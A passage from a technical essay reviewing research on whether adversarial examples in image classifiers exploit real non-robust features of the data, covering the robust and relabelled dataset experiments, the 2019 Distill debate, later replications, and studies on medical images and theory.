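4. Starting from $x_0$, change the pixels by gradient descent to make $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$ as small as possible. On CIFAR-10 this takes 1,000 steps, each of $\ell_2$ length 0.1, and all values stay within the valid range.
5. Store the resulting picture $x_r$ with the label "frog", and repeat for every image in the training set.

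The procedure resembles PGD, but it has no perturbation budget, so the picture can differ from the truck by as much as is needed to achieve the match. The finished pictures look odd, but a person would find that most of them fit their labels.

The procedure starts from a random image so that all other features are useless. The start images were drawn independently of the labels, so nothing in the truck picture correlates with the label "frog" across the dataset. The changes made in step 4, however, do depend on the frog. If raising one of the robust model's features always raised some fragile texture as well, that texture would also predict "frog" in the new dataset. The construction therefore assumes that features it does not optimise stay unchanged. Ilyas and colleagues state this assumption, but they could not enforce it because they had no access to the features outside $F_C$. Crawford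 and colleagues later concluded that fragile features do remain in such datasets.

Training on this dataset tests where the vulnerability comes from. If ordinary training or the network's architecture is enough to cause it, a network trained the ordinary way should be fragile whatever images it learns from. If fragile patterns in the data cause it, removing them should make the network more robust without changing the training method.

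### The control with a standard model

The second dataset comes from the same procedure with a standard model in step 1. Its pictures look much more like their start images than their targets, so a person sees a truck labeled "frog". The picture stays close to the truck, even without a limit on how much it can change, because gradient descent finds a nearby picture with roughly the same representation in the standard model as the frog.

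The features that should predict the label are now the ones a standard model uses, and evidently the fragile ones among them contribute most to the prediction, since the frog is hardly visible. The dataset is a useful control because its pictures have been through the same kind of optimisation as those in the robust dataset. If training on artificial pictures were enough to make a network robust, training on this dataset would do so too.

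The group also built both datasets from random noise instead of starting images, using 10,000 steps. The table gives accuracies on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, with attack budgets measured in the $\ell_2$ norm.

| Training data and method | Clean images | $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original data, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
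| Robust dataset from images, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robust dataset from noise, ordinary training | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Non-robust dataset from images, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Non-robust dataset from noise, ordinary training | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

At the smaller budget, changing only the data raised robust accuracy from about 4% to 48%. A weak attack could have produced a false gain, so the researchers tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second attack with a different loss, but accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points. They also trained other architectures on the two datasets and got the same results, which makes it unlikely that the images merely encode the weights of the network that produced them.

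The control reached 87.68% accuracy on clean images but had no robustness at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A version of the control generated from noise did much worse, and the researchers suspect that its images are too unlike photographs.

Training on the robust dataset still gives far less robustness than adversarial training, with robust accuracy of 21.85% against 70.90% at the larger budget. This is partly because the new network's robustness did not carry over fully to new images. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, its robust accuracy was 77.33% on its training images, 62.49% on test images put through the same procedure, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Accuracy therefore fell by about 15 points on new images and by another 14 when those images were unprocessed.

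*Adversarial training by proxy* is also useful in practice, because a finished dataset could save later users from having to run attacks during training. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) does this with dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a much smaller artificial one. The method records the path a network's weights take during adversarial training, smooths that path by averaging, and fits the artificial data to it. Networks trained on the result gain robustness without adversarial training of their own. The method is less informative about features, though. Ilyas and colleagues note that earlier dataset distillation aimed to write a trained model's weights directly into the inputs, whereas they wanted to control which features the images contained.

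### Relabelling adversarial examples

The robust dataset shows that removing some features makes a network less fragile, but not whether the fragile features alone are enough to classify images. The other two datasets test this by changing the labels while leaving the pictures almost unchanged.

1. Train a standard model on the original images.
2. For each image $x$ with label $y$, choose a target class $t$. In the random-class version, draw $t$ uniformly from all the classes. In the fixed-class version, use $t = (y+1) \bmod C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, so that every image of one class gets the next class in the list.
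3. Attack the standard model with targeted PGD, so that it assigns the image to $t$. On CIFAR-10 the attack takes 100 steps of $\ell_2$ length 0.1 and stays within a budget of 0.5.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label $t$.

In the usual CIFAR-10 numbering, deer come after cats, and trucks, the last class, wrap round to aeroplanes. The fixed-class dataset therefore contains thousands of ordinary-looking cats labelled "deer". The random-class dataset contains cats with every label, including about one in ten still labelled "cat". These correct labels are kept because, if the target always differed from the original class, a visible cat would be evidence against the label "cat", and a network could learn from that. When the target is drawn uniformly from all the classes, the visible features carry no information about the label.

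The perturbation is too small to change the robust features much, but it makes the standard model strongly predict $t$. Some non-robust features must therefore now indicate $t$.

| Feature in the original data | Random-class dataset | Fixed-class dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Useful but non-robust | Positive | Positive |
| Robustly useful | About zero | Negative |
| Not useful | About zero | Any value |

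The features in the last row do not predict the label on the original test set, so nothing a network learns about them can help it there.

A new network trained on the random-class dataset scored much higher than 10% on the clean CIFAR-10 test set. If adversarial perturbations only exploited accidents of the attacked network, the new network would have learned nothing useful for clean photographs and scored around 10%. The higher score suggests that the perturbations carry patterns that real photographs of the target class also contain.

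| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

These are accuracies on clean test images with their original labels. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects, and the $\ell_2$ budget there was 3. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes it includes, so if each of these contributed equally to the test set, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58%. That makes 64.4% look less impressive, but the relabelled training data don't favour this answer, because the fixed-class version gives the dog pictures another class's label and the random-class version makes all nine labels equally common.

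### Why the fixed class is the stricter test

The visible features are useless in the random-class dataset, but in the fixed-class dataset they are very useful during training and misleading at test time. A network that learns to call visible cats "deer" will fit the training set well and then misclassify every clean cat. A network can classify clean cats correctly only by relying more on the fragile features, which still indicate "cat" in a clean photograph of a cat. One that relied on the visible features would do worse than random guessing.

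In the artificial problem with one strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones, suppose the attacker shifts only the weak coordinates, as before, and then gives every input the opposite label. In the new training data, the average of the weak coordinates matches the label 99.87% of the time, and the strong coordinate matches it only 5% of the time. The best classifier therefore treats the sign of the strong coordinate as evidence for the opposite label. On a typical clean input, the weak coordinates add 18 to the log-odds of the correct class (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other class's) and the strong coordinate subtracts only 2.9, so the classifier is right on 99.4% of clean inputs.

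With only 400 weak coordinates, their average would still match the label on 72.6% of clean inputs. But it would typically add just 0.72 to the log-odds, so the strong coordinate would usually outweigh it, and the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs would be about 8%. So although a high score on a fixed-class dataset is hard to explain without fragile features, a low score is poor evidence that they are useless, since they may only be weaker than the visible ones.

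Ilyas and colleagues measured this competition by also scoring the CIFAR-10 network against shifted labels, so that "deer" counted as the correct answer for a cat. The network predicted the original class for 43.7% of test images and the shifted class for 16.2%, so the visible features influenced it, but less than the fragile ones did.

The group then rebuilt both datasets using a robust model instead of the standard one. An attack within the same budget seldom changes a robust model's prediction, so it should add few non-robust features of the target class. A network trained on the new fixed-class dataset scored 5.8% with the original labels and 65.5% with the shifted ones. It had mostly learned to match the visible features to the wrong labels, as the theory predicts when there is little else to learn. A network trained on the random-class version scored 25.2%, still above chance, perhaps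 because the attack also slightly shifts the robust features.

Researchers normally decide when to stop training a network by checking its accuracy on images set aside from the training data. In these experiments, those images carry the same altered labels, so a good score on them doesn't predict a good score on the real test set. The group therefore reported accuracy at the last step of training rather than the best accuracy reached during training. To guard against having tuned their methods to the CIFAR-10 test set, they also used CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of test images of the same ten classes. The random-class network scored 55% on CIFAR-10.1, and the fixed-class network scored 44%.

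### A repetition in 2026

Crawford and colleagues rebuilt all four datasets for CIFAR-10 and published their results in January 2026. Training on the random-class version gave 62.0% accuracy, close to the original 63.3%. Training on the fixed-class version gave 33.4%, about ten points lower than in 2019 but still more than three times chance. Their network trained on the non-robust dataset reached 81.5% on clean images.

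The benefit of training on the robust dataset depended heavily on the budget of the $\ell_\infty$ attack. At 3/255, ordinary training on this dataset gave 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 3.7% for a standard model and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255 it gave 2.0%, compared with 0.7% and 61.6%. The attacks were targeted, which makes them easier to withstand than untargeted ones with the same budget, so even the 2.0% figure overstates robustness to untargeted attacks.

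They also made a robust version of SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. Ordinary training on this version, instead of the original data, raised robust accuracy from 47.7% to 66.3% at a perturbation budget of 3/255, and from 4.0% to 12.7% at 8/255. Adversarial training reached 63.2% at 8/255. On both datasets, changing the data made ordinarily trained models more robust to small perturbations but helped much less against larger ones.

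### Architectures that learn these features are easier to fool

If different networks learn the same fragile features, an attack that alters those features to fool one network should also fool the others. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. It also gave Ilyas and colleagues a testable prediction, that an architecture good at learning one network's fragile features should be easy to fool with adversarial examples made for that network.

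The group made a fixed-class dataset with a standard ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. Accuracy on the clean test set measured how well each architecture had learned the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They then recorded how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled standard classifiers with the same architectures. The architectures that had learned more from the fixed-class dataset were also fooled more often by the transferred examples.

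Preetum Nakkiran, who wrote one of the published comments on the work, suggested repeating the comparison with targeted attacks and counting a transfer as successful only if the second network predicted the attacker's target class. The relationship held under this measure, which is stricter because a perturbation that merely disrupted the second network would cause varied errors and seldom produce that class.

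The correlation is based on only five architectures and could have a shared cause. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might both learn more from ResNet-50's examples and be easier to fool with them, whatever kind of feature is involved. Nakano (2019) also pointed out, in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, that the experiment measures how well an architecture captures the non-robust features of one ResNet-50, not non-robust features in general. VGG, an older family of image networks, was far behind the others on this measure, but it could still have fragile features of its own.

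Nakano wondered whether VGG's position might explain why style transfer works well with VGG and badly with an ordinary ResNet. Style transfer redraws one picture in the style of another by adjusting its pixels until a network's activations match chosen values. If those activations depend on features people can't see, matching them would give a picture that looks wrong, so a robust ResNet should do better. Nakano replaced the standard weights of a ResNet-50 with robust ones, left the rest of the code unchanged, and got much better pictures. Nakano compared the pictures by eye, after a small search for the best settings for each network.

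This explanation has trouble with VGG itself, whose predictions are only slightly more robust than those of a ResNet. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues looked at single layers instead. They measured how far an attacker could move a layer's output with a small perturbation, and divided this by the typical distance between the layer's outputs for two different images:

$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'} \|f(x') - f(x_1)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2\big]}.$$

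Here $f$ is a whole layer, $x'$ is a perturbed copy of $x_1$, and a lower value means a more robust layer. By this measure, the first few layers of VGG, which style transfer relies on, were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. Style transfer from a single layer also worked better when that layer was robust. So a network can have fairly robust early layers and still make fragile predictions, a difference that a single accuracy figure for an architecture doesn't show.

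### Biomedical images

CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN consist of everyday photographs. In April 2026, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* applied the random-class construction to five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images. The tasks cover tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST).

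For each task, the researchers trained a standard convolutional network, WRN-16-8, on images resized to 32 by 32 pixels. They kept the training images that it classified correctly, picked a random target class for each, and used 100 steps of PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 to make the network predict that class. They then trained a new WRN-16-8 on the perturbed images, with the target classes as labels. To a specialist, the new training set would look like the original images with incorrect diagnoses. The researchers used no pretrained weights, because pretraining on other images would have introduced additional features.

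The results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, because some conditions are much rarer than others. The networks trained only on relabelled images beat chance on all five tasks. They reached 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%.

The study also asked how well networks do without fragile features. For this, the researchers used TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss adds two terms:

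$$\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second measures how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities, and $\beta$, set to 5 here, is its weight. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the robust models on clean images and under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, with a budget of 4/255.

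| Task | Clean images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| PathMNIST | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| BreastMNIST | 74.75% | 64.79% |
| OrganSMNIST | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| OctMNIST | 72.60% | 59.00% |

The standard networks and the ones trained on relabelled images scored practically zero under the same attack. But the standard networks were the most accurate on clean images in all five tasks, with 88.55% on PathMNIST and 82.90% on OctMNIST. Discouraging fragile features lowered clean accuracy by between 2 and 12 percentage points. On PneumoniaMNIST, the network trained on relabelled images came within about two points of the robust model, so the fragile features alone were nearly as informative as the robust ones on that task.

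The ranking changed when the researchers degraded the test images with MedMNIST-C, which applies artificial corruptions such as blur, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression. Averaged over the corruptions, accuracy on PathMNIST fell to 24.89% for the standard network and 45.78% for the robust model. On the four-class OctMNIST, the standard network got 27.72%, barely above chance, and the robust model got 60.90%. Robust models did better than standard ones on every task except PneumoniaMNIST. The networks trained on relabelled images mostly fell to just above chance, except on PneumoniaMNIST, where they still did well.

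The researchers attribute the standard networks' decline to their reliance on non-robust features. The networks trained on relabelled images declined similarly, which supports this explanation but doesn't rule out other effects of adversarial training. Blur, noise and compression all disturb fine detail, and training on perturbed images might help against them whichever features a network uses. The researchers acknowledge that training on corrupted images could narrow the gap, and that they did not test natural shifts, such as images from an independent source.

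The main result, that fragile features predict the label, is better supported. It held on all five tasks when the researchers doubled the budget to 8/255, although accuracy rose slightly on some tasks and fell by more on others. But they used only random targets, so they did not run the stricter test, in which the visible features point to the wrong class, on any of the five tasks. They also tested only one convolutional architecture on small, two-dimensional images. They expect similar results for vision transformers and for larger or three-dimensional scans, but have not confirmed this.

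## Whether the changed features are patterns in the data or faults of one network

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the claim that adversarial perturbations contain patterns also found in real photographs, along with a reply from the researchers who had made the claim. The reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), contrasts two possible worlds. In World 1, a network gives weight to properties of the input that have nothing to do with classifying real images, and an attacker exploits this fault. In World 2, the attacker changes features that help to classify real images.

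The group argued that their relabelling experiments would have failed in World 1, because the second networks would have learned only properties that don't help classify real photographs. World 2 must therefore be at least part of the explanation.

They claimed that removing the bugs from a network would not be enough to make it robust. In their reply, they say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs (World 1), and they cite earlier proofs that overfitting or high-dimensional geometry can produce them. They also did not mean to blame the data alone, since some architectures may be unable to learn a fragile feature that the data contain.

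### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build adversarial examples that belong to World 1. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and this can bring in real features of that class. Aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, for example, so an attack that turns "dog" into "aeroplane" may make the picture slightly bluer. To keep such features out, he trained ten more ResNet-18 networks, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, from different random starts, and looked for perturbations that fool the attacked network $f$ but none of the ten. The attack minimises

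$$L(f, x', y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The first term is small when $f$ assigns the picture to the target class, and the second is small when the other ten networks still assign it to the correct class $y$. Nakkiran then tried the pictures on a newly trained ResNet-18. He also used each attack to build a fixed-class dataset and trained a new network on each dataset. The budgets were 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 2.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, which is five times the $\ell_2$ budget in the original experiment.

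| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the dataset, correct labels | The same, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

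An attack counts as fooling a network only if the network predicts the class the attacker chose. The non-transferring attack almost always fooled the network it targeted but almost never fooled a new one. Networks trained on its pictures learned little except to label visible cats as "deer".

The last result is slightly ambiguous because the second term of the loss also rewards changes that make the ten other networks more confident of the original class. A perturbed cat labelled "deer" may therefore contain additional fragile cat features, and a network that associates those with "deer" will do worse than chance on clean cats, whatever else the perturbation contains. Crawford and colleagues also built the random-class version, where features of the original class carry no information about the label. Training on it gave 11.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 62.0% for ordinary attacks.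 So the non-transferring perturbations seem to contain almost nothing about the target class that another network can use.

Engstrom and his co-authors accepted the result and thought it strengthened their case, because networks could learn nothing general from the examples that failed to transfer. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of how well architectures learn fragile features against how easily transferred attacks fool them, it fell on the existing trend line. They also argued that ordinary PGD does more than leak a trace of the target class. If it only leaked a trace, networks trained on the fixed-class data would mostly follow the visible features, but theirs had mostly followed the fragile ones. Nakkiran's figures for ordinary PGD agree with this under the $\ell_2$ norm but not under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where networks followed the visible features more often, by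 40.4% to 23.7%, though 23.7% is still more than twice chance.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern. His images are the size of CIFAR-10 pictures and either black (every pixel near −1) or white (every pixel near +1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. It became fragile later, probably because fitting the wrong labels forces its output to change steeply between nearly identical pictures. The effect requires both the pixel noise and the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues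 saw this as support for their view that the data matter, since the same network and training method give a robust classifier without the wrong labels.

In the same comment, Nakkiran also argues that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. Given any robust feature $f$, we can define a second function that equals $f$ on every input that can occur in the data and takes the opposite sign on nearby inputs that cannot. The two functions agree on all real images, so the second is just as useful, but a tiny perturbation reverses its sign. Every dataset with a robust feature therefore has a non-robust one as well, and we learn nothing about the data from the existence of non-robust features. I think this is right about the definition (Goh's mixtures of useful and useless features exploit a similar gap), but it is a weaker objection to the experiments, because we would have no reason to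 expect a network trained on such contrived functions to generalise from perturbed images to clean ones.

Nakkiran also pointed out that if training on cats perturbed towards "deer" and labelled "deer" teaches a network to recognise clean deer, then training on the same pictures with their correct label, "cat", should teach it to call clean deer "cats". Someone who could invisibly alter every training image could therefore make a network confuse classes of their choice without changing any labels. He derived this from the symmetry of the labels, which implies that the attack would succeed at the same rate as the original accuracy, 43.7%.

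### Robust cues in the random-class dataset

Goh's objection, in *Robust Feature Leakage*, concerns the other relabelled dataset. He asked whether networks trained on the random-class images might have learned from robust features after all, through the small shifts described earlier towards the new label.

To find out, he used the ten class scores of a robustly trained linear CIFAR-10 classifier as features. Because these features are linear, he could calculate exactly how far an attack can move them, and he confirmed that they remain useful under any $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these ten numbers per image as input. Its accuracy on clean test images was 23.5% after training on the random-class dataset and 6.81% after training on the fixed-class one.

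Chance is 10%, so the first figure shows that some robust information leaked into the random-class images. Goh called it a weak lower bound, because features from a robust deep network might reveal more leakage. He compared it with a total accuracy of 88%, but that is the published figure for Restricted ImageNet. The network trained on random-class CIFAR-10 images scored 63.3%, so leakage accounts for more of the CIFAR-10 result than his comparison suggests. But the attack that produced the datasets had a budget of 0.5, twice the length for which Goh certified his features, so some features he counted as robust may not have been robust to that attack.

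The 6.81% is below chance, as expected if robust features point to the wrong class in the fixed-class data. Goh found no leakage in that data and thought it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the 44% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-class dataset because of concern about leakage. Both sides came to treat the fixed-class result as the main evidence.

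### Learning from wrong labels without a perturbation

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether perturbations are needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then relabelled the 50,000 training images with the network's predictions and discarded those it had classified correctly, which left 18,768 unmodified photographs, all mislabelled. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set.

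Wallace explains this as distillation, the transfer of what one network has learned to another through the first one's outputs. He sees training on mislabelled adversarial examples as a case of learning from another network's errors. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about how that network classifies images. In a more extreme case, he trained a network on handwritten digits (MNIST) to 99.1% accuracy and used it to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels, scored 91.04% on real digits, and 94.5% after he adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match the digits.

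Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is close to their own hypothesis. Their experiments work across different architectures, so the second network cannot be copying the first one's weights and must be learning its features. For example, a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on that mistake can learn to associate green with frogs, and this association holds in real photographs. If the first network's features were useless on real data, a second network distilled from them would be useless too. They also cited Nakkiran's dataset, whose labels match the attacked network's predictions just as well, but training on it doesn't reproduce that network's behaviour.

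Wallace's smallest experiment is harder to fit into this reply. He scattered 32 points at random in a square, gave each a random label, trained a small network to fit them all, and attacked it. A new network trained only on the adversarial points with their wrong labels classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Because the labels were random, the data had no pattern to learn, so the second network must have recovered part of the first one's boundary from the positions of the errors. This was one run in two dimensions, where 32 points nearly cover the space, and recovering a boundary this way is much harder with images of 3,072 numbers. Still, the result means that learning from adversarial errors does not by itself prove that a pattern is real. That also requires testing on new data, which the CIFAR-10 experiments did.

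*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a similar account in geometric terms. In this account, real images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images. A network's class boundary runs close to this surface, with shallow dimples that leave cats just above the boundary and, in the paper's example, guacamole just below. An attack pushes a cat straight down through the boundary. If one pushes all the cats down and all the guacamole up, swaps the labels and trains again, the new boundary has to pass above the displaced cats and below the displaced guacamole. It ends up near the old one and classifies clean images correctly, even though up and down mean nothing in real images. The account depends on the new boundary staying close to its training points, because a flat boundary along the original surface would separate the displaced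 images equally well but leave every clean image undecided.

### Why perturbations can be enough to learn from

A theory of the effect came in 2024. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a network with one hidden layer that separates two classes, $y_n = \pm 1$, and assume that the $N$ training images $x_n$ are nearly perpendicular to one another. After long enough training, such a network classifies a new image $z$ by the sign of

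$$b(z) = \sum_{n=1}^N \lambda_n\, y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle,$$

where $\langle x_n, z\rangle$ is the inner product and the $\lambda_n$ are positive weights of similar size. In effect, the network compares $z$ with every training image and adds up their votes. This function is linear in $z$, so its gradient is the same everywhere, and the strongest $\ell_2$ perturbation of image $n$ towards a new label $\hat y_n$ is

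$$\eta_n = \varepsilon\, \hat y_n\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}.$$

The perturbation is the same for every image except for its sign. It is a weighted sum of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted, and it looks like noise because thousands of images overlap in it.

Now train a second network on the perturbed images with the new labels. Its boundary has two parts:

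$$\frac{\sum_n \hat\lambda_n \hat y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \hat\lambda_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{b(z)}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}.$$

The first part comes from the visible images and their wrong labels. The second is the original classifier $b(z)$ multiplied by a positive constant. If the new labels are random, the terms in the first part mostly cancel. The perturbations add up because they all point the same way after accounting for their labels. For a test image $z$ that weakly resembles many training images, the first part is at most of order $d/N$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, and the second is of order $d/\sqrt N$. The second is therefore larger by a factor that grows like $\sqrt N$, or about 100 for 10,000 training images, ignoring constants. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images, whose wrong labels then determine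 the prediction.

The assumption of nearly perpendicular images is strong, and it forces the budget to shrink as the training set grows. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same three researchers, drops this assumption and allows any data distribution, any budget and any length of training. It instead requires a very wide hidden layer, whose width must grow with the square of the input dimension, although about 100 units were enough in the paper's experiments with Gaussian data. Each weight in such a wide network hardly changes during training, which keeps the mathematics close to linear. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a small remainder. The second network agrees with the first on any input far enough from the class boundary, provided that two simplified versions of the networks give that input the same sign.

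Kumano and colleagues present their theory as a justification of the feature hypothesis, and it explains how something that looks like noise can carry information about a class. But they prove only that the second network imitates the first, whether or not the first network's predictions are correct. The proof does not require the labels to be predictable from the images. With random labels, the perturbation would still be a sum of the training images, and the second network would still copy the first, much as in Wallace's example with 32 points. The theory shows that perturbations encode the training set, but whether they encode a pattern in the data depends on whether the first network generalises. The main theorem of the first paper covers only random new labels. For the stricter case, in which all labels are reversed, the researchers also had to assume that standard networks concentrate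 on non-robust features.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* offers a partial explanation that is compatible with this theory. In this explanation, the perturbations contain features of the target class that people could recognise, and these features match the new labels even though the pictures as a whole do not.

### Useful for what?

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks thought the *Distill* debate was too narrow. They said researchers who study changing data already accepted that networks rely on superficial correlations, which help on familiar data and fail when the data change, and that non-robust features are a special case of this. Their example was a network that learns to classify images from fine, high-frequency detail that people can hardly see. Engstrom and colleagues liked the example and agreed that small perturbations are only a fraction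 of the changes that matter. They disagreed about the history, saying that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that would disappear as models improved, and had not attributed it to useful features.

If fragile features are superficial, other ways of training might not pick them up. Li and colleagues tested this in 2023 with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of one image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They took robust and non-robust datasets built from supervised networks, trained an encoder on each dataset with each of these methods and with ordinary supervised training, and fitted a linear classifier to the encoder's output. They divided the classifier's accuracy by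 the accuracy the same method reaches when it learns from the original images, and took the lowest ratio across the four methods.

On CIFAR-10 the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. With supervised training alone, the 2019 figures had been nearly equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust images gave a ratio of 0.645 under supervised training and 0.141 with the diffusion model. Fragile features taken from a contrastive network were also much less useful under other kinds of training. Built up from noise, they gave 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with contrastive training, 18.71% with supervised training and 10.09%, which is chance, with masked image modelling.

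Adversarial examples showed the same division, transferring well among three supervised architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3) but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li's group concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method, like the meaningless trigger pattern in a backdoor attack, which predicts a class only because an attacker added it to the training data.

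I don't think the comparison with a backdoor holds. A backdoor trigger predicts nothing in clean photographs, while the fragile features predict the correct class of unmodified test images. Li's experiments measure which patterns each method picks up. Training without labels does not particularly favor representing a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting a label. It strongly favors representing the visible picture, which in these datasets shows the wrong class. The difference between methods is also less sharp than the headline result suggests. An attack on the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%. Accuracy fell to 33.20% when the attack left out the random alterations and extra layers used in contrastive training and simply pushed the perturbed image's representation away from the original's. An attack on the classification loss lowered it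 to 0.78%.

Li's group also found that the robust datasets confer little robustness. Under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, a supervised network trained on one of them kept 12.37% accuracy, and the self-supervised encoders did worse. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, randomly altering the training images with flips, crops and changes of colour raised robust accuracy from 8.24% to 20.76%. The group took the weak robustness as a sign that part of the vulnerability must lie in the model, not only in the data.

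### Measuring how many adversarial examples are bugs

By 2023, then, there was good evidence for both worlds and no estimate of their relative size. Crawford and colleagues supplied one in January 2026. Their measure is the ensemble score introduced earlier. Let $\tilde f$ be the averaged class probabilities of four networks trained in exactly the same way as the attacked network $f_0$, but from different random seeds. For an image $x$ of class $y$ and its perturbed copy $x'$ with target $y_{\text{target}}$, the score is

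$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[JS\big(\tilde f(x_1)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_2)\big)\big]}.$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator is the average distance between clean images $x_1$ of class $y$ and $x_2$ of class $y_{\text{target}}$. Dividing by it corrects for the larger distances that confident networks produce. Suppose the distance is typically 0.8 between clean images of cats and deer, and 0.04 between a perturbed cat image and its original. The score is then 0.05, so the perturbation hardly changed the outputs of the four other networks, and the example is probably a bug of the one network that misclassified it.

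The group checked this reading in two ways. In the learning test, new networks learned almost nothing about clean images from non-transferring examples, which Nakkiran's method builds to leave the ensemble's predictions unchanged. The second test applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes from training to adversarial examples. A network trained with these alterations should rely on features that survive them, so an attack that uses the network's features should survive them too. With a budget of 16/255, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label after a random alteration, compared with 3.9% of non-transferring examples. After the alteration, 85.7% of the non-transferring examples returned to their correct label.

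Both checks compare ordinary attacks with examples deliberately made to have low scores. These examples have to fool one network while the others still classify them correctly, and a perturbation that meets both conditions might be fragile enough to fail when the image is cropped, whatever its cause. The gap between 95.1% and 3.9% is so large that I doubt this fragility explains all of it, but bugs that arise in ordinary attacks may be less fragile.

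The table gives the percentage of successful CIFAR-10 attacks with a score below 0.10, the loosest of the group's three cut-offs, for ResNet-50 networks trained in four ways. All attacks used 100 steps of targeted PGD in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

| Budget | Standard | Sharpness-aware | Standard training on the robust dataset | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
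| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
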